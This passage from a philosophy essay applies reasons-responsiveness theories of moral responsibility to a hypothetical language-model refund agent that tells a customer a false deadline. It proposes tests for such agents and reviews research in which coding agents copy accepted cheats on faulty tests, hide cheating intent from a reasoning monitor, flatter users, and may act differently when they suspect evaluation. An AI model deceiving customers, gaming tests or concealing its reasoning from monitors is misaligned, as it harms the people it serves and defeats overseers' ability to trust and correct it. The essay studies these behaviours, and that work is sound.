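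Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that he is therefore to blame. They point out that people can be responsible for morally neutral acts, and that someone can be a candidate for resentment without it being right, all things considered, to resent him. They want to distinguish Fred from someone who has a truly irresistible urge or whose brain another person is manipulating. They add that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, so Fred's mechanism could have responded even to the wedding.

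That last claim is hard to believe. Terror may move Fred when love for his daughter cannot, in which case his reaction to the fire is little evidence of what he could have done for her sake. Todd and Tognazzini report that many commentators have rejected the claim, and that Fischer later argued, in *Free Will Revolution Continued*, that the theory can do without it. Michael McKenna proposed requiring that an agent react in more than one scenario, though in fewer than the pattern for receptivity requires.

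Coates and Swenson keep a low threshold for responsibility but let it come in degrees above that threshold. In their example, Marcia, like Thomas, fails to collect a friend from the airport, but she fails because depression makes it hard for her to leave the couch. She would get up for a million dollars or a fire. An agent's degree of reactivity depends on how different things would have to be for her to act on a sufficient reason. Much less would have had to change for Thomas to leave the house, so he is more responsible and deserves more blame. This account also seems right about Fred. Fischer and Ravizza, by contrast, hold that only blameworthiness has degrees.

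The receptivity condition also has a gap. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, not yours. His mechanism seems regular enough to count as receptive, since the theory does not require perfection, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that this blind spot makes his whole pattern of recognising reasons unintelligible. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping other people either, even though he knows that their pain matters.

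One repair is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. If your friend sees that a promise to Jim binds him, he can hardly claim he cannot see that a promise to Jill does too. This deals with the original Tony case, but not with a Tony who is blind to pain in general and responds to every other type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini therefore add a condition that there must be a scenario with the same mechanism in which the agent recognises the reason he actually had. This condition is especially useful for language models, because training could plausibly leave an agent honest about medicines and allergies but unable to see anything wrong with a false refund deadline. An average over many topics would hide that blind spot.

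### Which mechanism?

The test depends on what counts as the same mechanism, and Williams notes that Fischer has never clearly said how to decide. If the description of Fred's mechanism includes everything about his state of mind on the wedding day, it includes his calm, so the scenario with the fire involves a different mechanism. If the description is just "practical reasoning", Fred has the same mechanism as everybody else, and the description leaves out his phobia. Coates and Swenson choose a description between these two for Marcia, holding her *depressed* practical reasoning fixed. That is sensible, but it assumes that depression belongs to the mechanism and a sudden fire to the circumstances.

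Williams also objects to the word "mechanism". Reasoning is something people do, and describing it as the operation of a mechanism makes it look like something that happens in them. That makes it puzzling how the result could be anyone's action. This objection seems less serious than the one about sameness, because any compatibilist has to allow that an action can also be described as a causal process.

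McKenna later suggested treating responsiveness as a property of agents. *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) endorses a similar view for the criminal law, attributing responsiveness to whole agents and not to "submechanisms" within them. This avoids having to individuate mechanisms but brings back the problem of Black, because Jones as a whole, in his actual situation, would not have done otherwise for any reason. A defender has to set Black aside when asking what Jones can respond to, which comes close to asking about Jones's undisturbed deliberation again.

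Carolina Sartorio's account of reasons-responsiveness makes freedom depend only on what actually caused the action. According to Franklin's (2016) review of her book *Causation and Free Will*, she holds that an agent is sensitive to reasons when he acts because of the reasons for the action and also because sufficient reasons against it, from a wide enough range, are absent. For example, if Frank shoots Furt but would not have done so if Furt had had five children, the absence of five children is among the causes of the shooting. Fischer and Ravizza also claim to look at the actual sequence, but they test it by what would have happened in other scenarios.

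Franklin doubts that absences are causes in the way Sartorio needs. He also argues that if they are, the absence of Frank's own reasons would have caused the shooting too, by triggering an intervener like Black, so Frank's reasons would not make the difference that Sartorio requires of a cause. *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom* (2018) likewise questions whether her account is consistent with Frankfurt's cases. In practice, her account may not differ much from Fischer and Ravizza's. The usual evidence that an absent reason helped cause an action is that its presence would have prevented the action, and Fischer and Ravizza ask for the same evidence.

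### Competence without mechanisms

Susan Wolf and R. Jay Wallace also base responsibility on rational capacities, but neither relies on mechanisms. Wolf holds that responsible agents must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. On her view, a person is not responsible for acting on repellent values if his upbringing gave him those values and left him unable to appreciate anything better. But someone who is so good that she could not betray a friend still deserves praise, because she can do the right thing. Williams objects that people with less moral ability do worse things, and do them more often, so Wolf's view excuses those whom others have most reason to hold responsible. In Frankfurt's case, if Black wants Jones to do something wrong, Jones cannot do the right thing, so Wolf also has to explain why Jones still seems responsible when he does wrong on his own.

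Wallace bases responsibility on fairness. He argues that it is fair to hold people responsible if they have a general power to grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly. They need not have been able to use that power on the particular occasion, just as a fluent French speaker still knows French on a day when she cannot find a word. Critics reply that a general power is little help to someone whom earlier causes prevented from using it. Wallace admits that he largely takes the notion of a general power for granted, and Fischer and Ravizza's scenarios are one way to make it more precise.

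A language model agent could do well on Wallace's view and badly on Todd and Tognazzini's. If it regularly weighs moral reasons properly, it has the general power that Wallace requires. But Todd and Tognazzini require it to be able to recognise the one reason that mattered to this customer, and it may be unable to do that.

### The mechanism in a language model agent

timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, argues that language models easily satisfy a requirement to consider reasons, because they are open to persuasion and stronger arguments persuade them more. Porter (2024) assesses them against a functional definition of free will that draws on Dennett and emphasises responsiveness to reasons. Neither standard is as demanding as Fischer and Ravizza's. A model that changes its mind in a discussion shows some receptivity, but the refund agent has to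 act on the reasons it recognises while it is handling refunds.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes the related point that a system may represent a moral judgment without controlling whether it acts on it. The refund agent might judge that the customer should get her money but have no tool for paying her. Lacking the tool would excuse the agent's failure to pay but not its lie, because it could write a true date as easily as a false one.

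The smallest candidate for the agent's mechanism is a forward pass, the single computation that turns the context into scores for the next token. This is too small because the lie spans many tokens, and a plan started in one pass may need dozens more to complete. A chain of written reasoning is closer to deliberation. If the agent wrote that the deadline was still open, that the customer would lose 400 euros, and that refunds must stay low, and these steps then shaped its answer, they are an obvious place to look for a response to reasons.

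Keshet denies that such reasoning is deliberation, because the system selects among alternatives by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising reasons as reasons. This fairly describes one technique, in which software generates several chains and keeps the most common answer without weighing the reasons for it. But Keshet's argument does not settle what happens within a single chain, where a consideration in an early step can change the conclusion. Whether it does is an empirical matter, and the written steps may not accurately show what drives the answer.

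The largest candidate is the whole agent loop, including its tools, memory and any software that checks messages. Suppose the retailer installed a filter to replace every true deadline with a false one, but the model lied on its own and the filter never acted. The loop would have sent a false date whatever the reasons. Like Black, the filter did not intervene, so its presence should not excuse the agent. Now suppose a filter blocks any date that contradicts the order record. The loop would be very sensitive to the truth, even if the model were not at all. In both cases the best candidate is the process that actually ran, from reading the order record to sending the message. This includes the tool calls and reasoning that led to the message, but not components that did nothing.

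### Does a new prompt make a new mechanism?

Varying a language model agent's reasons means changing its context, which can also change how it responds to reasons. Adding "the customer needs this money for rent" gives the agent a fact that counts against deceiving her. Adding an instruction to play a ruthless negotiator who never thinks about customers changes how the agent treats every such fact. The first is like telling a person something, and the second is more like hypnotising them. We can usually tell these apart in people, but a language model receives both as text in its context.

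A workable rule is to keep the weights, sampling settings, available tools and system prompt fixed and vary only the facts of the case. This is somewhat too strict, since a new company policy requiring honesty would also be a reason and would normally appear in the system prompt. The rule could allow such additions if they state a consideration that bears on the choice. The tester should settle on a rule before looking at the results. Otherwise, anyone who wants to excuse the agent can attribute each honest answer to a different mechanism.

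A test of reasons-responsiveness has to leave the instruction to keep refund costs down in place. Deleting it was part of List's test of whether the aim of saving money caused the message. If the agent becomes honest when the instruction is deleted, that shows only that it doesn't lie without a motive, not that it can respond to reasons for honesty while it has one. Similarly, Thomas might well have gone to the airport if no film had been on, but that would not show that he could give up a film to keep a promise.

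### Is one scenario too cheap?

Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity looks trivially easy to meet for a system that samples its outputs. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being sampled unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. If the refund agent gives the true date in 5 per cent of reruns, 100 reruns of the same context have a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one true answer. Almost every sampling agent would therefore be reactive if a single honest run were enough.

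A lucky draw doesn't satisfy the definition, however, because the agent has to do otherwise *for* the reason it recognises. With a sampling agent, the probability of a true answer before and after a reason is added is better evidence of a reaction than any one output. If mentioning the rent leaves the probability at 5 per cent, the honest runs are no evidence that the agent reacts to the customer's need. If it raises the probability to 60 per cent, the agent has probably reacted, even though it still lies in two runs out of five. Raising the temperature can also produce more true answers, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to tell the truth.

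Even the original 5 per cent of true answers might depend partly on the facts. One could test this by changing the order record so that the deadline really has passed. If the agent still tells 5 per cent of customers that the deadline has not passed, its true answers in the original case were accidental.

A more serious weakness is the claim that an agent able to react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason. Training can reward an agent for reacting to one sort of reason and not to another, so an agent that becomes honest when a customer mentions a lawyer may never become honest because a customer is poor. One reaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent can react to other reasons. A better condition would require the agent to react to reasons of the same general kind as the one it ignored. Coates and Swenson's idea that responsiveness comes in degrees is also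 easier to apply to language model agents than to people, because a tester can add reasons of increasing strength to the same context and record where the answer changes. An agent that needs only a reminder that the customer is relying on it resembles Thomas, while one that needs a threat to shut down the retailer resembles Fred.

### Acting for a reason and acting in line with one

A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheating would lose him customers acts in line with honesty, but not for its sake. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists the similar complaint that artificial systems act merely in accordance with reasons among sceptical views of AI agency. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* also holds that conforming to a norm is not enough for accountability, since the action must stand in the right relation to the agent.

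Part of this difference shows up in behaviour. If the refund agent gives the true date because honesty matters, it should also do so when the customer describes her need in unfamiliar words, and the word "rent" should not have the same effect in a message about a rented bicycle. If it does, the agent is reacting to vocabulary. Asking the agent for its reasons is a poorer test. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that people have always treated the ability to give reasons as a sign that someone can answer for an action, and that language models reproduce exactly this sign.

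But even a reliable causal link may be the wrong kind. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to get rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire causes the movement, but he does not let go for that reason. Similarly, a mention of hardship might cause the refund agent to produce a stock apology that happens to quote the order record. To rule this out, we would want evidence that the agent represents the hardship as counting against the lie, and that this representation leads to the true answer.

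Some sceptics will not accept any evidence of this kind. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, for instance, holds that only a sentient being can respond to moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions require an agent to recognise reasons and react on that basis, and do not mention feeling. A sceptic therefore has to argue that an agent cannot recognise a moral reason without feeling.

### What the refund agent would need

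The refund agent meets the condition, with the repairs above, if the following are true of the process that wrote the false message, with the instruction about costs still in place:

- It recognises reasons against the message in a pattern that an outsider can understand. If a loss of 400 euros counts, so does a loss of 4,000, and the customer's surname makes no difference.
- Some of these reasons are moral, such as the customer's trust in what the agent tells her. A risk of legal costs to the retailer is not enough.
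- In at least one scenario with the same open deadline, it recognises that the open deadline is a reason to tell her so.
- Some added reason of the same general kind makes a true answer more likely, and does so because the agent takes it to count in favour of honesty.

An agent could meet Fischer and Ravizza's original definition of reasons-responsiveness while behaving very badly. Suppose its reasoning regularly acknowledges that deceiving a customer would wrong her, but it deceives every customer except those who mention a lawyer. It recognises moral reasons and reacts to a legal one, which is all the definition requires. Now suppose a second agent tells the same lies to the same customers, but its training has left it unable to see a customer's loss as a reason for anything. It would not meet the definition, so on their theory it would not be morally responsible for any of the lies.

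## Testing whether language models respond to moral reasons

The retailer's logs record only what its refund agent did given the reasons it faced, so a tester could not use them to determine whether the agent can recognize a customer's loss as a reason to be honest. The tester has to change the reasons and run the agent again to find out.

### A protocol for the refund case

The tester leaves the agent's set-up unchanged, including the instruction about costs, and adds one sentence to the customer's message. In one version the customer writes, "I need this money to pay my rent." In the other she writes, "I bought this lamp to match my sofa," which is equally long but gives no moral reason. Almost any addition to the context changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so without this control the tester might mistake the effect of a longer message for an effect of the customer's need.

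Building good pairs takes care. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), the two versions of each phrase differ in one to three tokens and have the same total length. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing each pair's intended category, and the researchers kept the 227 whose ratings matched it closely enough. A refund test needs a similar check, since a sentence that seems irrelevant to the tester may matter to other people.

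For each run the tester records two things separately: whether the agent's written reasoning treats the added fact as a reason to be honest, and whether its message gives the true deadline. Let *c*₁ and *c*₀ be the shares of runs in which the agent cites the added fact as such a reason, with the moral sentence and the control sentence respectively. Let *a*₁ and *a*₀ be the shares in which it gives the true deadline. Then

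receptivity score = *c*₁ − *c*₀

reactivity score = *a*₁ − *a*₀

With *n* independent runs of each version, the standard error of the reactivity score is √{[*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) + *a*₀(1 − *a*₀)]/*n*}.

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column comes from further runs in which the tester changed the order record so that the deadline really had passed.

| Added sentence | Deadline open: agent cites the added fact as a reason | Deadline open: agent gives the true deadline | Deadline passed: agent falsely says it is open |
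|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 170 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 22 of 200 |
| Sofa | 6 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 8 of 200 |

The receptivity score is 85 − 3 = 82 percentage points. The reactivity score is 45 − 10 = 35 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 27 to 43. Suppose the agent tells the truth in 86 of the 170 runs in which it cites the rent. In the other 84, it acknowledges the reason and lies anyway, much as Thomas knowingly broke his promise.

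If the agent instead rarely cited the rent, and the rent did not make it tell the truth more often, the failure would probably be one of receptivity. If it cited the rent in 170 runs but told the truth in only 20, it would have failed to react to this reason. If the rent made no difference but mentioning a lawyer raised the rate of true answers by 60 percentage points, the agent would be reacting to the wrong reasons.

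The last column helps detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, attributes models' tendency to agree with users to training that favours the work human evaluators prefer. A customer who needs rent money wants to hear that the deadline is open, so an agent that aims to please her will say so whether or not it is true. In the example, the sentence about rent raises false assurances by 7 points and true ones by 35, so sycophancy probably explains only a small part of the effect. If both had risen by 35 points, the agent might still have been responding to her need, which is a moral reason, but not to the moral reason against lying to her.

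Testing one sentence about a hardship 200 times measures that sentence's effect precisely but provides little evidence about other hardships. A serious test might use 40 hardships, each with its own control, and base its margin of error on the variation between hardship-control pairs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) takes this approach, with 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas. Running more trials on the same dilemmas makes each estimate steadier without increasing the number of dilemmas tested.

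A reactivity score of zero is ambiguous, because an agent that always tells the truth gets the same score as one that always lies. Huang deals with a similar problem by fitting the formula

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is how strongly the model favours one option, *m* is the push from a change of wording, and *s* is small if the model switches sharply between options. One can use the same formula for an added reason. If *m* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2, an undecided agent with θ = 0 tells the truth 62 per cent of the time when the push favours honesty and 38 per cent when it favours lying. For an agent with θ = 0.8, the figures are 99 and 97 per cent, although the push is just as strong. A tester who finds that an agent is always honest should therefore increase the temptation until the agent sometimes lies, for instance by saying that the branch has nearly used up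 its refund budget.

### An early attempt with dilemmas

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave GPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus a version of the trolley problem at a temperature of zero. A self-driving car had to kill either its passenger or two pedestrians, and each model rated both outcomes from −100 to 100 before choosing. All four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter told them that the passenger was their mother, all four chose to kill the pedestrians instead. Porter then added pedestrians until each model switched back, which happened at 3 for o1-preview, 5 for Claude Opus, 8 for GPT-4 and 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With friends pleading, these numbers rose to 5, 30, 10 and 500, respectively.

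These tipping points are useful because they measure how strong a reason has to be before a model acts on it, as Coates and Swenson's degrees of responsiveness require. The rest of the design is weak. Porter made no irrelevant edits as a control and would have rejected the hypothesis only if the decisions had stayed the same. Any change therefore counted as responsiveness, including changes under social pressure, which the models later described as an undue influence. The ratings were also unreliable, since two of the models gave values below −100, the bottom of the scale.

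Porter also asked the models to look for inconsistencies in their decisions and to describe any cognitive dissonance. All four reported inconsistencies, and Porter concluded that they had experienced discomfort. A sycophantic model would report inconsistencies whenever asked, so the answers are weak evidence of self-correction and even weaker evidence of discomfort. The experiment shows that these models' stated choices depend on the number of lives and on personal ties. It does not show how the models would act, or whether an irrelevant addition of the same length would also have changed their choices.

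### When the wording changes the answer

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people and varied features that should not affect the answer. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people in conflicts between self-interest and the common good, but had a stronger preference for doing nothing (omission bias) in moral dilemmas.

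404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models made the altruistic choice about half the time when it required a change of course, such as leaving a job, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People made it about half the time in both cases. The researchers also adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked about each in opposite forms, such as whether someone was wrong to do something and whether he would be wrong not to. The gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

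Omission bias may be a response to a morally relevant feature, because many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The effect of opposite phrasings is harder to defend. If a model advises someone to stay when asked "Should I leave?" and to leave when asked "Should I stay?", the wording has determined its advice. This would be like finding a large effect of the sentence about the sofa in the refund protocol.

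The biases probably come from chatbot training and are avoidable in transformers, which counts against Keshet's use of these results to support the view that no transformer-based system can be morally responsible. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, all with the same architecture. Dolan reports that the version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version trained only on next-token prediction did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments.

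Huang repeated the yes–no test on ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model that answers "no" may reject the proposal, favour the word "no", or favour the option printed first or last, and a single pair of questions can't separate these influences. Huang therefore varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the labels independently. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 toward approving whatever the question proposed. This fell to +0.22 when Huang requested more reasoning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already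 found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers.

Huang then let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers. The decisions also closely matched the models' separate numerical ratings of the options, with a median correlation of 0.87. Many models therefore seem to have fairly steady judgments, which a yes–no format distorts, so a test in that format can make an agent look less receptive to reasons than it is. The distortion still matters if the agent has to use that format in its work. A refund agent that writes to customers may express its judgment well, while one that has to fill in "Approve refund: yes or no" may deny refunds because of the format.

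### Finding the reason, and remembering the answer

An agent also has to pick out the moral reason from everything else in its context. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on eight models with 1,000 short cases. The researchers asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history, and asked again. The additions often changed how many features the models listed, but under every kind of addition the lists stayed similar in meaning, above a threshold the researchers had set. The method needs no agreed list of correct features, and no second model whose own moral sensitivity would be in doubt.

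*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant images and stories shifted models' moral judgments by 30 per cent or more in some cases, even where the right answer was obvious. Kilov and colleagues took their stories from this study, but found that models' lists of moral features stayed stable. Models may be better at recognising moral reasons than at using them, but only a test of both abilities on the same models could establish that. Stable lists alone also don't show that a model recognises reasons, because a model that listed "harm and fairness" for every case would be perfectly stable. The refund protocol therefore also needs a moral fact that ought to change the answer.

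A model can give good answers from memory without any sensitivity to reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of difficulty the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Models have already learned the standard moral test questions and the experts' commentary on them, according to a UAB Reporter (2026) article on the work of co-author Joshua May. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the relevant considerations.

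They recommend unfamiliar cases, including one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. They also want testers to vary relevant and irrelevant details in the same question. For example, a lie to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while telling it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

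In the refund case, a tester could compare the rent with a hardship that the agent has probably never encountered. For example, the lamp might make a neighbour's hearing aid buzz, and the customer can afford another lamp only if she gets her money back. If mentioning the rent raises the rate of true answers by 35 points and mentioning the hearing aid raises it by 3, the agent may have learned how to treat customers who mention rent without learning why their need matters. It may also consider the neighbour's trouble minor, so the tester needs two hardships that annotators rate as equally serious.

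### Agents that copy a cheat

Most of these studies test what models say someone should do. Vaid tested what agents do, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and mostly recent models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. They also gave agents an honest alternative, which was to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they could not complete the task.

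Of the GPT-5.6-Luna agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that the automatic checker had accepted a cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a comparison across models, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

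Some of the experiments closely match the refund protocol because they changed only the record's description of the teammate's code, not the code itself. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, agents worked alone with no example to copy, but were told in one sentence that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given that sentence.

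Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and also that the record shows them how to cheat. The second explanation helps explain why 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected. Neither explanation gives the agents a good reason to break the rule. GPT-4.1 agents copied the cheat 80 per cent of the time even when a header said the record was for information only, compared with 86 per cent without the header. This counts against the defence that accepted work shows agents what the people in charge really want, as new employees learn from colleagues which rules matter.

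The same agents could also respond to reasons for honesty. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings had less effect when the record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted; 82 per cent of agents then cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

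These results suggest that the agents could recognise the reason but failed to act on it. The rule was in every agent's instructions, and a reminder or two often got agents to follow it. On Coates and Swenson's scale, such an agent is close to Thomas, although an accepted cheat moves it further away. It is less clear that the reason was a moral one. Writing code to fit a faulty test is deceptive, but an agent could obey the rule simply because it was an instruction.

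A refund agent that can read how other agents closed similar cases might be influenced in the same way. If the retailer's system marks conversations in which an agent gave a false deadline as "resolved", an agent that is honest when tested alone may start to lie. The tester should therefore also vary the earlier cases the agent can read.

### Can one trust the written reasoning?

The receptivity score depends on written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the answer. In Vaid's experiments, agents that cheated often cited the acceptance as their reason, and the label experiments confirmed that acceptance made a difference. But Vaid treats the label experiments as the stronger evidence, because other researchers have found that written reasoning can omit the causes of a model's behaviour.

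Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its intentions. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading models' reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's judgment part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues later found that concealment can arise even when training penalises only the final actions, and that it can carry over to new tasks.

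The refund agent's reasoning could be misleading. The agent might cite the rent because training rewarded considerate language, while the instruction about costs determines what it tells the customer. It might also tell the truth because of the rent without ever mentioning it. As a first check, in the invented results the agent told the truth in 86 of the 170 runs in which it cited the rent, but in only 4 of the other 30. This suggests that the citation matters, though something else could have caused both the citation and the honesty.

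A better check is to edit the agent's reasoning. The tester stops the agent before it writes to the customer, replaces the sentence about rent in its reasoning with one about the sofa, and lets it continue. If true answers become much rarer, the original sentence helped produce them. If they don't, the sentence may have had no effect, or the agent may have responded directly to the mention of rent in the customer's message, which is still in its context.

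When the two scores conflict, the reactivity score should usually count for more. If an agent becomes honest with customers in need, however they describe that need, it must have registered the need in some way, even if it never mentions it. An agent that neither mentions the need nor reacts to it is harder to classify, because it may have noticed the need and ignored it. The tester can then ask the agent directly what reasons there are against giving this customer a false date.

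### When the agent suspects a test

A model may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Suppose the refund agent responds to hardship only when a conversation looks artificial. A tester could then measure a reactivity score of 35 points while real customers get no benefit. The agent might still count as responsible on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, like the thief who would stop only for a guard. But the tester would have mistaken a reaction to being watched for a reaction to the customer's need.

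This is a particular risk with invented dilemmas. Porter's story about the car is easy to recognise as an exercise because a language model has no mother. Vaid's problems come from a published set called ImpossibleBench, and the experiments do not rule out that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved its perfect record partly by recognising problems of this kind. Kilov and colleagues added unrelated chat histories, which bring a test somewhat closer to ordinary use.

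The refund tester can make the test even more realistic by taking real conversations from the retailer's logs, changing one sentence in each, and rerunning the agent on a copy of the order database. The tester can also tell the agent in half of the runs that the conversation is an evaluation. If the reactivity score is much higher in those runs, the agent is probably reacting to being observed. If the score is the same, that is weaker evidence that observation has no effect, since the agent might suspect a test in every run.

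### Looking inside the model

Any set of behavioural tests covers only finitely many cases, so it may not distinguish an agent that represents hardship as a reason against lying from one that has learned to give accurate answers after certain descriptions of trouble. Testing new wordings makes the second explanation less plausible but cannot rule it out. Behaviour also cannot show whether the agent's recognition of the reason led to the honest answer in the right way or by accident, as with Davidson's climber.

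Liga and colleagues looked for the internal causes of moral verdicts in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They ran a model on two versions of a phrase, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and copied the output of one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) from one run into the other. If the copied output shifts the model's verdict, that head helps produce it. The two versions are equally long partly so that their tokens line up for this test.

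The heads that affected moral verdicts were just as important for verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence. On an existing set of ethical scenarios, removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. Most of the internal features that had seemed to respond to morality responded mainly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

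A model that uses the same machinery for moral and non-moral judgements may still recognise moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to recognise some moral reasons, but not to have a separate part for doing so, and psychologists disagree about whether people have one. The models could also distinguish which standard was at issue, giving the annotators' answer the highest probability for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. However, removing the internal direction that carried this information weakened moral preferences by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested. The models' verdicts seem to depend mostly on a general representation of better and worse, and only a little on whether the question is moral.

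These were fairly small models completing phrases, not agents with tools and an incentive to lie. With access to the refund agent's weights, a tester could record the internal activity that the rent sentence produces and copy it into a run with the sofa sentence. If true answers then rose from 10 per cent toward 45, the customer's need would be affecting the agent's answers through that activity. The case that the agent recognises need as a reason would be much stronger if the same activity also appeared when customers described other hardships, but not when they mentioned a rented bicycle.

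A less demanding method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Vaid trained one on the small model Llama-3.1-8B to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label itself registered as permission. A probe also shows only that a model contains some information, and researchers have to intervene on the activity to learn whether the model uses it. Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, so a retailer that uses a closed model through its developer's interface has to rely on behavioural tests or what the developer discloses.

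## Ownership, training and manipulation

Even if the refund agent passes every test of reasons-responsiveness, it could still lack guidance control on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because the mechanism that responds to reasons must also be the agent's own. A hypnotist might give someone a new way of deliberating that responds to reasons very well, but it would seem wrong to hold that person responsible for the results. A language model agent raises a similar worry, since its developer gave it whatever way of deliberating it has.

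### Taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. This requires certain beliefs about herself, not a public declaration. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, quotes their three conditions:

- She sees herself as a source of action, so that some things happen in the world because of what she chooses and does.
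- She accepts that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes, P. F. Strawson's name for responses such as resentment, gratitude and indignation to the will that others show.
- She bases both beliefs, in an appropriate way, on her evidence.

Children usually meet these conditions gradually. A child pushes a playmate, sees him cry, and hears from her parents that she should not have done it. After many such episodes, she accepts that people may fairly respond to her in this way. She then owns her ordinary deliberation and doesn't have to take responsibility for it again each time she uses it.

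Mele tests the conditions with Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target of the reactive attitudes. Surgeons implant the opposite belief in him overnight, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Phil now meets the second condition, but his new belief is not based on evidence, so he still does not own his mechanism. Yet few people would deny him credit for his work. The evidence condition may therefore be too strict, at least when the implanted belief hardly affects the person's conduct.

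Phil's case matters for language models because post-training can implant either belief. A developer can reward a model for saying that AI systems are never to blame, or for saying that it takes full responsibility. If the first kind of training produced a real belief, the model would fail the second condition, and the developer would have excused it from blame by training it to deny that it can be blamed.

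### Can a trained model meet the conditions?

The condition about being a source of action is the easiest for an agent to meet. When the refund agent makes a tool call and the database shows that a payment has gone out, the agent can treat the payment as the result of its call and plan accordingly. It is much harder to tell whether the agent accepts that a customer may fairly resent it, because a model trained on human text will write "that was my mistake" after a complaint, as people often do.

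Whether such a statement meets the evidence condition depends on where it comes from. Reinforcement learning looks a little like the child's education, because the model acts, the outcome receives a score, and the model changes. But the child can treat her parents' anger as evidence about herself, whereas a training algorithm can change a model's weights without the model representing the score. An agent that keeps records of its past cases, including the complaints that followed, has better evidence about itself.

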